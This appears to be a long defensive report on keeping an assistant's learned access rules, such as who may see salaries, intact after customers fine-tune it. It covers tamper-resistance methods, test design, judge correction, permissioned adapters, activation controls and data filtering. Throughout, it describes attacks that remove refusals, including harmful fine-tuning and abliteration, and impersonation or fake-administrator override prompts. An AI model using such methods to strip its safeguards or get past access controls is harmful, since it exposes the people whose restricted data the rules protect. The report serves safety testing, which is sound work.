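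The effect on task accuracy varies. In a test on medical exam questions, Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard, which tries to preserve the internal features behind refusals, kept more refusals than plain LoRA but lost 1.7 points of accuracy. A related method, AsFT, gave less consistent results when Wang and colleagues compared it with PACT. AsFT discourages updates outside the directions that separate an aligned model from an unaligned one. In the same mathematics test with 10% harmful data, it roughly halved Qwen2.5 7B's harmful compliance, to 48%, and kept 80.5% accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, harmful compliance was 95% with AsFT, compared with 87% under ordinary training.

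### AdaLoc and a key made of weights

AdaLoc limits which weights may change, for a different purpose: it makes a stolen copy of a model useless. Its key is a withheld set of weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes the procedure:

1. The owner ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights and takes the top 5% as the key.
2. To lock the model, the owner sets the key weights to zero and stores their real values in protected hardware.
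3. To adapt the model to a new task, the owner trains only the key weights and freezes everything else.
4. An authorised user's system writes the latest key values back into the model and runs it normally.

Earlier locks withheld some weights but let later training change the others, so those weights could learn the new task without the key. AdaLoc prevents this by putting everything the model learns into the key. A thief who takes the locked file after an update gets the same frozen weights and zeros as before.

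The main test adapted an image classifier to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, where guessing scores 1%.

| Lock | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 88.88% | 1.02% |

An attacker may also try to retrain the locked copy. With up to 20% of the task's data, the best attempt reached 6.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. On two easier image tasks with ten categories each, the best attempts reached 26.6% and 28.3%, well above chance but far below the authorised accuracy of more than 91%.

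In nine comparisons on images, training only 5% of the weights lowered accuracy by less than one point relative to full fine-tuning, and often raised it. The drop was larger on some text. In a test of classifying tweets, one model scored 66.2%, compared with 74.5% after full fine-tuning.

The experiments covered image and text classifiers, not generative models, and the paper acknowledges that large generative models may not have such a compact and stable set of decisive weights. Even if AdaLoc worked on the salary assistant, it would lock the whole model, so the assistant could not answer the clerk's printer question while withholding the finance director's pay. It also would not protect the learned refusal during an update, because it concentrates all the customer's training on the most influential weights, and the refusal may well depend on some of them. A provider might use AdaLoc to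 guard against theft of the weights file, but would still need the paired examples for the salary rule.

### Repairing the tuned model

If the tuned assistant has started to reveal salaries, the provider can try to repair it without repeating the fine-tuning. SafeLoRA edits a finished adapter and needs no data or further training. For each layer, it projects the adapter's update onto the directions in which a safety-trained model differs from its base model. If the projected update is too different from the original, SafeLoRA replaces the original with it.

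Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B after training on school mathematics.

| Version | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The most accurate version was a good trade-off, cutting harmful answers by more than half and accuracy by only 0.7 points. The safest version lost most of what the customer's fine-tuning had added. The repair can also backfire. On Qwen3 8B after science training, even the safest version gave harmful answers more often than ordinary LoRA did (6.6% against 5.7%) and lost 10 points of accuracy.

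*CSULoRA* (2026) proposes shrinking, rather than deleting, the parts of an update that lie outside the safety directions. A supplier could adapt either method by replacing the general safety directions with the difference between its assistant's weights before and after permission training. The supplier has both sets of weights, but nobody has reported trying this.

Retraining on a few examples is another option, since general refusals came back quickly in Guo and colleagues' tests. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes patching a tuned model with a single example. Restoring a permission takes at least two examples, a refusal and a matching answer, and probably many more. The provider can also average the tuned model's weights with those of the permission-trained release.

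A provider that controls the system prompt can add worked examples to it without changing the weights. Bakman and colleagues inserted between 2 and 32 good answers on the affected subject, which nearly eliminated the bad privacy advice. An instruction to pay attention to context helped much less. It lowered the rate of bad privacy advice by at most 6 points and sometimes made answers on the other subjects worse. For the salary assistant, the prompt could show a few questions with the correct reply for each role, though this would make the prompt longer on every request.

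### What hosted services check and what they let customers do

The large services' published rules cover general harms. According to OpenAI's guide, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories and blocks deployment if too many replies fail in any one of them. Microsoft screens both the training data and the tuned model for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, its guide says. Neither guide describes a test that asks the model the same question under two roles.

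One invented customer's model gave salaries to the clerk in 35 of 100 tests, and the other's refused to give them to human resources in 40 of 100. Both models could pass a harm filter, because neither a correct salary figure nor a polite refusal contains anything violent or hateful. If the provider also enforced limits of, say, 5% for false permits and 10% for false denials, it would decline to serve either model. The supplier would have to give the provider the access rule, because the provider has no other way to know it.

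The service also determines which of these methods a supplier can use. Mixing needs only control of the training file, so it suits any service that accepts the customer's own examples. Google Cloud's training settings do not include a drift penalty. Thinking Machines' Tinker lets the customer choose the loss, so a supplier acting as the customer could add a drift penalty.

If a supplier lets its customers run the training themselves, Tinker's flexibility allows them to leave out the penalty and the paired examples. They can then download the weights, and after that, declining to serve the model no longer prevents anyone from using it.

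## How to test whether a permission survives

Whoever trains the tuned assistant, someone has to ask it restricted questions under different roles before employees start using it. A full test has five steps:

1. Write the access policy as a table of roles and resources, with test questions for every cell.
2. Decide which error rates are acceptable.
3. Measure the released model.
4. Change copies of it in the ways that customers are likely to.
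5. Ask each changed copy the same questions and compare its error rates with the limits.

Most of what researchers know about how such tests go wrong comes from general refusals. The salary figures below are invented.

### The policy table

The table gives the right outcome for every role and resource.

| Resource | Human resources | Line manager | Warehouse clerk | Role line missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
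| A named employee's salary | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The pay band for a job grade | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| The date of the next payday | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Printer faults | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |

The supplier asks each question in the same words under every column, so only the role changes. The payday row detects a model that has started to refuse anything about pay, and the last column covers the case where login software omits the role line. If a secret string unlocks the answers, the columns become the correct key, no key, a wrong key and an almost correct key. The almost correct key matters because IdentityLock accepted synonyms of its wake word, and later training could widen the range of words accepted.

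The questions should come in several styles, because style can reverse the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and found the tuned model safer than the original on one set of harmful questions but less safe on another.

The supplier should save some questions for a final test. It can use the others to choose between saved versions of a model, but the version that scores best on them may have done so partly by luck. In the final test by Klisura and colleagues, neither the questions nor the pairings of role and database had appeared in training.

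### How many questions to ask

Suppose a tuned assistant refuses the clerk on all of 300 independent salary questions. If its true false permit rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099 .$$

If 300 tests produce no false permits, we can rule out a false permit rate above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a lower one. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this "rule of three" when no cases of a side effect appear in a trial.

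To judge risk in real use, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. If people without permission send 10,000 restricted requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 false permits a day.

| Test result | Highest plausible false permit rate | False permits a day at that rate |
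|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 in 300 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 3 in 300 | 2.6% | 260 |
| 0 in 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0 in 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits, or even zero, but few existing tests are large enough to show that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of harmful prompts. Seven had the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but even the largest, with 2,100, was too small to rule out 0.1%.

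The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent. If the supplier writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, the model may treat all ten versions alike. The 300 replies then carry about as much information as 30, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. The limit also rises to 9.5% if the supplier spreads 300 questions evenly over ten restricted cells and wants a separate limit for each cell, because each cell gets only 30 questions.

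Small tests can also make a model appear to change when it hasn't. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes training and testing one configuration twice. After an attack, the two refusal rates differed by 20 percentage points, but the test had ten prompts, so the gap came from two replies. Telling a 50% refusal rate from a 40% rate takes several hundred prompts per model.

### Asking the same question more than once

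A model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Much of this depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions on the same prompt flipped 7.8% of the time on average at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. The supplier should therefore test at the temperature employees will get and at any others they can choose.

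Sampling one reply per question gives a fair estimate of the average false permit rate across many questions, but it won't identify the questions where the model fails only occasionally. A clerk can keep asking, and if the model reveals a salary one time in ten, five attempts give the clerk a 41% chance of seeing it at least once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures at every temperature it covered, and many of them appeared only after repeated sampling. It makes sense to repeat the most sensitive questions 20 or 50 times and report those results separately.

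Even at temperature 0, two runs of the same model can disagree slightly, because the way a server groups requests affects rounding. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between runs that should have been identical. Most of the changes cancelled out, but a difference of about one percentage point between two models may be noise.

### Setting the limits in advance

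A supplier that sets its limits before seeing the results is less likely to accept whatever the model scored. Suppose it uses the limits suggested earlier for a hosted provider, 5% for false permits and 10% for false denials. To be confident that the true rates are below these limits, it has to compare the limits with the highest plausible rates, not the observed ones. With 300 questions testing for each error, the model passes if it makes no more than 8 false permits and no more than 21 false denials.

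This rule is strict enough that the hypothetical assistant that answered the clerk 4 times in 100 as shipped would probably fail before any customer had changed it, because it would make about 12 false permits in 300 questions. With 3,000 questions it would usually pass, because the range around 4% would be narrower. Measuring the released model first reveals this problem while the supplier can still fix it.

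The limits should also reflect traffic. At 10,000 restricted requests a day, a 5% false-permit rate would mean 500 false permits a day, which few employers would accept for salary information.

### Which changes to try

The supplier can't test every possible customer, but it can cover the choices that earlier experiments found to matter.

| What to vary | Starting point | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
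| Data | Typical support tickets | General instructions such as Alpaca; tickets without the role line |
| Amount | 1,000 examples | 100; 10,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00005; 0.0005 |
| Method | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| Merging ratio | No merge | 90%, 70% and 50% of the assistant's weights |
| Prompt template | The role line as the login software writes it | The customer's own instructions added; a misspelt role |
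| Random seed | Five seeds | More if the results disagree |

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, advise changing one thing at a time, but some settings are hard to vary separately. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger dataset also means more training steps, so either could explain the result. Full fine-tuning usually needs a lower learning rate than LoRA, so the fairest comparison uses the rate at which each method does best on the tickets.

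Changing one thing at a time also saves work. Trying every combination of the first four rows would take 54 configurations, or 270 training runs with five seeds each, while starting from one configuration and changing a single row each time takes 8 configurations, or 40 runs. This method could miss a combination that is worse than either change alone, so the supplier should add at least one harsh run, such as full fine-tuning on 10,000 tickets at a high learning rate. The merging and template rows need no further training, because the supplier can make those changes to finished models.

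Fraser and colleagues also used a control that would help explain a failure. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, and it ended up much less harmful than when they used the datasets' original answers. If a permission survives training on the assistant's own replies to the tickets but fails with the agents' replies, the cause is probably in what the agents wrote.

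These runs cover accidental damage. To test for deliberate removal, researchers need an automated search for the settings that most weaken the permission, similar to the search Hossain and colleagues ran in TamperBench.

### Why one training run misleads

The random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model with different seeds and gave each copy 440 harmful requests. Harmful compliance varied most among the copies of Llama 3.2 1B after four passes through Dolly, from 73% to 82%. Cao and colleagues reported a wider range for Qwen3 14B, from 10% to 36%.

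Results don't always vary this much between seeds. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports harmful compliance rates of 75.3% for a Mistral model and 41.0% for a Llama model, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points over three seeds. Glass and colleagues repeated one run five times and measured refusal rates between 13% and 16%, although they chose a condition in which later training had barely changed the behaviour.

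False denials may vary more than false permits. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds on Qwen3 8B and found that they differed by up to 8.0 points on one measure of wrongly refused harmless requests, but by at most 2.3 points on unsafe answers. A test that repeats only the clerk's questions could miss most of this variation.

Five successful runs are only weak evidence that the next will succeed. By the calculation used for the 300 questions, the failure rate could be as high as 45%, because at that rate five runs in a row would still pass about 5% of the time. The supplier's runs show which settings are risky, but each customer still has to test the model it intends to use.

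### A preservation score for false permits

Glass and colleagues' preservation score needs only a change of variable. Let $F$ be the false permit rate:

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{tuned}}}{F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{released}}},$$

where "before" means before the supplier's permission training. Suppose the original model answered 92% of the clerk's restricted questions, the released assistant answers 2%, and the customer's version answers 20%. Then

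$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{92 - 20}{92 - 2} = \frac{72}{90} = 0.80 .$$

The score is correct, since 80% of the permission training's effect remains. But at 10,000 requests a day, the clerk now gets 2,000 restricted answers instead of 200. To keep the false-permit rate at or below 3%, the score would have to be at least 0.99.

The score helps compare models that started with different rates, or rank training settings by how much damage they do. The decision to ship should depend on the false permit rate itself.

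A small denominator makes the score unstable. If the original model already refused most of these questions and the supplier only cut the leak rate from 10% to 2%, a later rise to 4% gives a score of 0.75. That looks worse than 0.80, even though the model leaks far less. Glass and colleagues attribute Qwen3 14B's low brevity score partly to this effect.

The same formula is almost useless for false denials. A model that answers 92% of salary questions regardless of who asks has a false denial rate of 8%. If permission training lowers that rate to 6% and fine-tuning on a customer's tickets then raises it to 40%, the score is −16. It is clearer to report that the assistant now refuses human resources staff 40% of the time.

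The score also needs a confidence interval. Glass and colleagues resampled their 100 prompts 10,000 times, keeping each prompt's results for all the versions together. Llama 3.1 8B without its refusals scored 0.47, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.57.

### Telling the failures apart

A permission test can detect indiscriminate refusal if it includes requests that the model should answer. Counting false permits alone is not enough, because a model that refuses everyone produces none. Wang and colleagues had this problem in *Safety Offset Learning* when they tried to check their theory by training models to refuse. A model that refuses indiscriminately does well on every safety measure they used, so they could not tell whether it had kept its safety training or lost the ability to respond selectively, and they left the question open.

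| Human resources gets | The clerk gets | Ordinary tickets | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct salaries | Refusals | Good replies | None |
| Correct salaries | Correct salaries | Good replies | The model ignores the role |
| Refusals | Refusals | Good replies | The model refuses the whole topic, or the role or key has stopped working |
| Refusals | Refusals | Refusals | The model refuses almost everything |
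| Nonsense or wrong figures | Nonsense or wrong figures | Poor replies | The model has lost capability |

The third row needs a further check, which requires access to token probabilities. The supplier compares the refusal margin on the same question with and without the key. If the two margins are nearly equal, the model no longer responds to the key. If they are still far apart but both favour refusal, the key still has an effect and the model has become more cautious overall. These faults need different repairs, so the supplier should report results for key holders and for people asking public questions separately.

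Lost capability is easy to mistake for safety, because a model that has lost the salary data can't reveal it. In TamperBench, the TAR model resisted tampering best among the ready-made defended models, but it had also lost much of its general ability. The human-resources column guards against this mistake if the supplier checks that the figures are correct instead of just counting replies that aren't refusals.

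A judge can also wrongly mark replies as unsafe, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judge did with single-letter replies. To help flag incoherent replies, they recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. They also suggest putting test questions in the format of the customer's task. If the customer has trained the assistant to sort tickets into categories, the test could ask the clerk's question as a multiple choice between salary ranges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work in which models refused open questions but answered when given forced choices like this.

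### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Few suppliers can read tens of thousands of replies, so another language model usually does the scoring. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for its errors. Applied to false permits, let $s$ be the share of real leaks that the judge catches and $c$ the share of harmless replies that it correctly clears. If it flags a share $r$ of all replies, the estimated false permit rate is

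$$\hat F = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge flags 90% of leaks and 5% of harmless replies. If the released assistant's true leak rate is 2%, the judge flags $0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.7\%$ of its replies. The formula then recovers the true rate, $(0.067 - 0.05)/0.85 = 2\%$.

| | Before permission training | As released | After the customer's tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
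| True false permit rate | 92% | 2% | 20% |
| Share the judge flags | 83.2% | 6.7% | 22% |

In the judge's figures, a tenfold rise appears as a little over threefold. The preservation score is still 0.80, because constant errors shrink the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The score loses this advantage if the judge is less accurate on one version of the model than on another.

Such differences are likely, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy often fell close to chance when the attack, the model or the subject changed. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only replies to harmful requests that another judge had already flagged. Judges may do better on plain salary questions, but people should still label replies from both the tuned and the released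 assistant when they estimate $s$ and $c$.

Those estimates are uncertain too. If people label 100 harmless replies and the judge wrongly flags 5, its true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%. That range is much wider than the 2% false permit rate the supplier is trying to measure. Ignoring the judge's errors is worse. In tests reported in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), confidence intervals from uncorrected scores were too narrow and missed the true value every time when the judge's bias was substantial.

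When leaks are rare, people can read every reply that the judge flags, which in this example is about 20 in 300. They should also read a sample of the others, since the judge misses some leaks. If they find no leaks among the flagged replies and the judge catches 90% of leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate after 300 tests rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

Salaries allow a simpler check. The supplier knows the restricted figures, so software can search each reply for them, including replies that open with a refusal. The search won't catch partial leaks or paraphrases such as "a little over ninety thousand", so the judge and human readers still have to check for those. The supplier also has to decide in advance whether an invented salary counts as a false permit, since it shows that the refusal failed but reveals no real salary.

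### Why inspecting the weights is not enough

Comparing the customer's weights with the released ones may not show whether the permission survives, though it would be much quicker than asking thousands of questions. In Glass and colleagues' experiments, later training often brought refusals back while leaving the edit that had removed them almost intact. Across 20 runs, they found no significant correlation between how far refusals returned and how much of the original pattern in the weights came back.

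The later training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along a random one, but nearly all of that change was perpendicular to the change that would have undone the edit. Glass and colleagues think the models developed other ways to produce refusals, but did not trace these. If a permission behaves similarly, the weights the supplier changed could look intact while the clerk reads salaries. A large change to the weights is equally hard to interpret, because it may be unrelated to salaries.

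The refusal margin depends on how all the weights act together on a particular prompt, so the practical way to find it is to run the model on that prompt. A checksum, a short code computed from the file, can show only whether the weights match a version the supplier has already tested. If they do, the earlier results still apply, but a new system prompt, temperature or role format calls for a new test.

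## Where to enforce access when customers can change the weights

A checksum can show that somebody has changed a model, but it can't prevent the change. The supplier therefore has to decide before shipping what will keep the warehouse clerk from seeing the finance director's salary if the learned refusal fails. That decision depends mostly on where the salary figures are stored and who runs the software around the model.

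| Choice | Where the salaries are | What has to stay intact | What training on tickets can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the trained permission | In the weights or the prompt | The learned refusal | Cause false permits or false denials |
| Add a check outside the model | In a database or the weights | The checking software | Nothing to the check itself |
| Keep restricted data or adapters on a server | On the server | The login and loading software | Make answers worse for people with access |
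| Leave the salaries out | Nowhere in the product | Training data without salaries | Add salaries, if the tickets quote them |

An access check outside the model works best before any data reaches the prompt. If the payroll database rejects a clerk's lookup, no salary reaches the prompt. A check on the finished reply is weaker because it has to recognise a salary in whatever form the model wrote it. A database check can't protect salaries trained into the weights, so the supplier should keep salaries out of the training data.

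### Adapters that load only for people with access

Some companies do want a model to learn from restricted records. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, proposed PermLLM, which keeps each body of restricted knowledge in its own adapter. They group training records into security domains, and all the records in one domain require the same credentials. Payroll could be one domain and support tickets another. Each domain trains one LoRA adapter on a frozen base model. A request then goes through four steps:

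1. Software outside the model authenticates the user.
2. It looks up the domains that the user may access. The user can't change this list.
3. It loads the adapters for those domains.
4. The model answers using only its base weights and the loaded adapters.

The clerk's questions therefore run on weights that were never trained on payroll data, and no prompt can extract a figure those weights don't contain. Locket instead uses adapters to make a model refuse. A software error that leaves out a Locket adapter gives somebody a feature they haven't paid for. The same error is safer with PermLLM, because it gives somebody with permission a worse answer.

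Users with access to several domains are harder to serve. The researchers tried running several adapters at once and averaging their effects (Activate), merging the adapters beforehand (Merge), and training a new adapter on the combined data (Union). They asked questions from two domains, first with the right adapters loaded and then with adapters for other domains. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate Llama 3.1 8B was with the right adapters.

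| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (sensitive science and security) | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 3 | 4 | 24 |

A small gap here mostly means that people with permission get poor answers, since an adapter that isn't loaded can't leak anything. Union did best on every dataset, but it needs an adapter for every combination of domains that some user can access. Four domains could require up to 15 adapters, though a real company would probably need only a few.

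Jayaraman and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell from the model's output probabilities which domain was active. With one domain loaded, the auditor scored between 0.93 and 1.00, where guessing would score 0.5. This shows that the adapters behave differently, but it doesn't measure leaks. The guarantee against leaks comes from the loading rule, so it fails if users can tamper with their credentials. The researchers also say that the method does not yet support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains or scale well beyond a handful of domains.

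They did not test later fine-tuning, but the design suggests that a customer could train a new adapter on support tickets without changing the payroll adapter. The ticket adapter might interfere with payroll answers for human resources, but it could not reveal a salary to the clerk if none of the loaded weights had learned it.

This protection disappears if an agent quoted somebody's pay in a ticket. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) acknowledges this limit in a related design, where a key in the prompt controls which adapter answers but not what that adapter has learned. (The paper's system, LOCKET, is different from the Locket described earlier.) A supplier using either design has to sort the training records correctly, because an adapter trained on one misfiled payslip can reveal it to everyone who uses that adapter.

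Microsoft's *FineACL* project studies access control for models that companies fine-tune on internal data. Microsoft has deployed the project's solution in Copilot Tuning, its product for this kind of fine-tuning.

### Controls on the model's internal state

Other systems use the same weights for everyone and change the model's internal state, or activations, while it answers. One such system is AAAC, described in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It first records the model's activations on sample questions for each permission class, then averages them to get an anchor for that class.

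When a question arrives, AAAC measures how far the model's state is from the anchor for that user's permission. If the distance is small, the model answers normally. If it is very large, the system refuses. In between, it shifts the state $h$ towards the permitted anchor $c_p$ and away from each forbidden anchor $c_j$:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha(c_p - h) - \beta\sum_j (c_j - h).$$

Suppose, in one dimension, that the state is 2, the permitted anchor is 0 and the only forbidden anchor is 3. With the default settings, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the new state is $2 - 1.2 - 0.02 = 0.78$, much closer to the permitted anchor.

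In tests on three models with synthetic company questions, AAAC's violation score was 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the access rules were only in the prompt. The score measures how often restricted departmental terms appear in replies, so it isn't a false permit rate. Impersonation attacks, whose results are easier to interpret, succeeded 8% to 10% of the time with AAAC and 28% to 31% of the time with rules in the prompt. Replies were 10% to 25% slower with AAAC than from a model with no permission rules.

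The shift itself may reduce violations less than these results suggest. The violation score was 1.3% at the default setting, and it stayed the same when the researchers set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the pull towards the permitted anchor. Setting $\beta$ to zero did not change it either. Perhaps the outright refusals prevent most of the violations, or the test was too small to detect the shift's benefit.

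Some of the same researchers developed Permit, which learns a small correction for each permission level instead of using averages. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on questions about medical-system records, with four roles and four levels of access. They measured the leakage rate, which is the share of replies that revealed restricted information. They also measured the F1 score, from 0 to 1, which reflects how completely and accurately the replies gave the information the user was allowed to see.

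| Control | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: leakage | Qwen2.5 7B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet, an earlier activation method | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

Permit greatly reduced leaks while withholding little from people who had access. It also withstood prompts that told the model to ignore its rules or claimed administrator privileges. On Llama 3.1 8B, leakage under these attacks was 1.0%, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt. Permit added at most 0.14 seconds per reply compared with prompt rules.

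In these tests, the software had already put the documents containing restricted information into the prompt. If a salary has its own database field, leaving that field out of the prompt is simpler and safer. Permit makes more sense when permitted and restricted facts share a paragraph and software can't easily separate them. Sun and colleagues present Permit as an addition to ordinary access control and offer no formal guarantee.

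All these methods require a trusted party to control the software and computer that run the model. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can send unlimited questions but can't steal credentials or alter the model's weights or policies. For PermLLM, the trusted party has to control which adapters load. For AAAC and Permit, it has to ensure that the correction runs on every request and uses the right permission. As with Locket, anyone who downloads the weights can run them without these controls.

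Fine-tuning also creates a problem for AAAC and Permit, even when the runtime is secure. Both rely on measurements or corrections fitted to one set of weights, and training on support tickets could shift the states they depend on. Neither paper tested this. A provider should refit the control after each update and repeat the test for both roles.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering information out of the training data removes it for everybody, whereas a permission withholds it only from some users. An attacker can't unlock the information by changing the weights, but human resources can't unlock it with a role or key either.

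O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well the effects of filtering training data last. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version removed all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

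The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the kind of material that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards in the comparison could withstand. The result for harmless data is more relevant to ordinary customers. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, but did not give the filtered models the restricted knowledge.

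This resistance has limits. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so computing power was hardly an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training data. They say the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The same obstacle is much stronger for salaries. Someone could in principle teach a filtered model biology from published papers, but they would need to know the finance director's salary before they could teach it to the model, and then they wouldn't need the assistant to reveal it. Leaving salaries out of the training data therefore protects them even if an attacker can train the model without limit, provided that no copy remains in a ticket, an email or a forgotten spreadsheet in that data.

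Human resources staff can still get answers if the software gives the model the salary figures they ask about. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The paper counts this as a weakness for open-weight models, because anyone can supply the passage, but suggests that a provider hosting the model could connect it to a restricted database only for trusted users. The salary assistant's software would similarly check the user's role before fetching the figure from payroll.

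Filtering has to be thorough to have this effect. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, it roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology-related datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction. After both models had lost their refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. A supplier that deletes only half the payslips from its training data should expect similarly little effect.

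Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were not consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a scientific question, but not to write something offensive. A salary is a precise fact, so a supplier can leave it out of the training data, but filtering can't teach a model to treat two roles differently.

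### What developers test before releasing open weights

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it on the assumption that someone would remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% and preserved its other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

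In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the rest. Overall it performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. It was generally a little stronger than other open-weight models, but the researchers had not fine-tuned those in the same way, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could already do with them.

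OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that, even after this fine-tuning, the larger model did not reach the high-risk level in biology and chemistry or computer security. OpenAI thus relied on what the model could do without its refusals, not on whether the refusals would last. A supplier can apply the same reasoning by asking whether it would accept everybody reading everything the weights contain. By this test, it can't publish weights that contain salaries.

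Thinking Machines took a similar approach in 2026, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It did not treat refusals as a lasting safeguard for its Inkling models, so it fine-tuned versions of them adversarially before release. It also brought in outside testers, who found either no meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models or safeguards that were not meaningfully weaker.

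This isn't yet a common standard. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the decision to release depends entirely on the developer's judgement, and that thousands of modified models without safeguards are already available on Hugging Face. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, calls for developers to test resistance to "abliteration" (editing a model to remove its refusals) before open release. It also calls for extending legal obligations to the companies that run models for others.

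The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access to the model, because testers who can only send prompts can't assess changes to the weights. It also notes that some developers release content filters alongside open weights. These filters protect only customers who choose to run them.

Companies continue to release open models partly because customers want to modify them. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and promotes open weights as a way for customers to run it on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. A supplier building on such a model should expect its own customers to do the same.

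### Duties after somebody changes a model

Under European law, some companies that modify a general-purpose model count as its provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out the original amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider this way has provider duties only for its modification.

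Few customers will come close to the computing threshold. Suppose the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes it on 10,000 tickets of 500 tokens each, three times over. That is 15 million tokens, so full fine-tuning would use about a millionth of the original computing. The threshold is more than 300,000 times higher than that. Most suppliers that add a permission to somebody else's model will also fall far below it. But a small update can still destroy the salary rule, so the threshold can't be used to decide whether a permission needs retesting.

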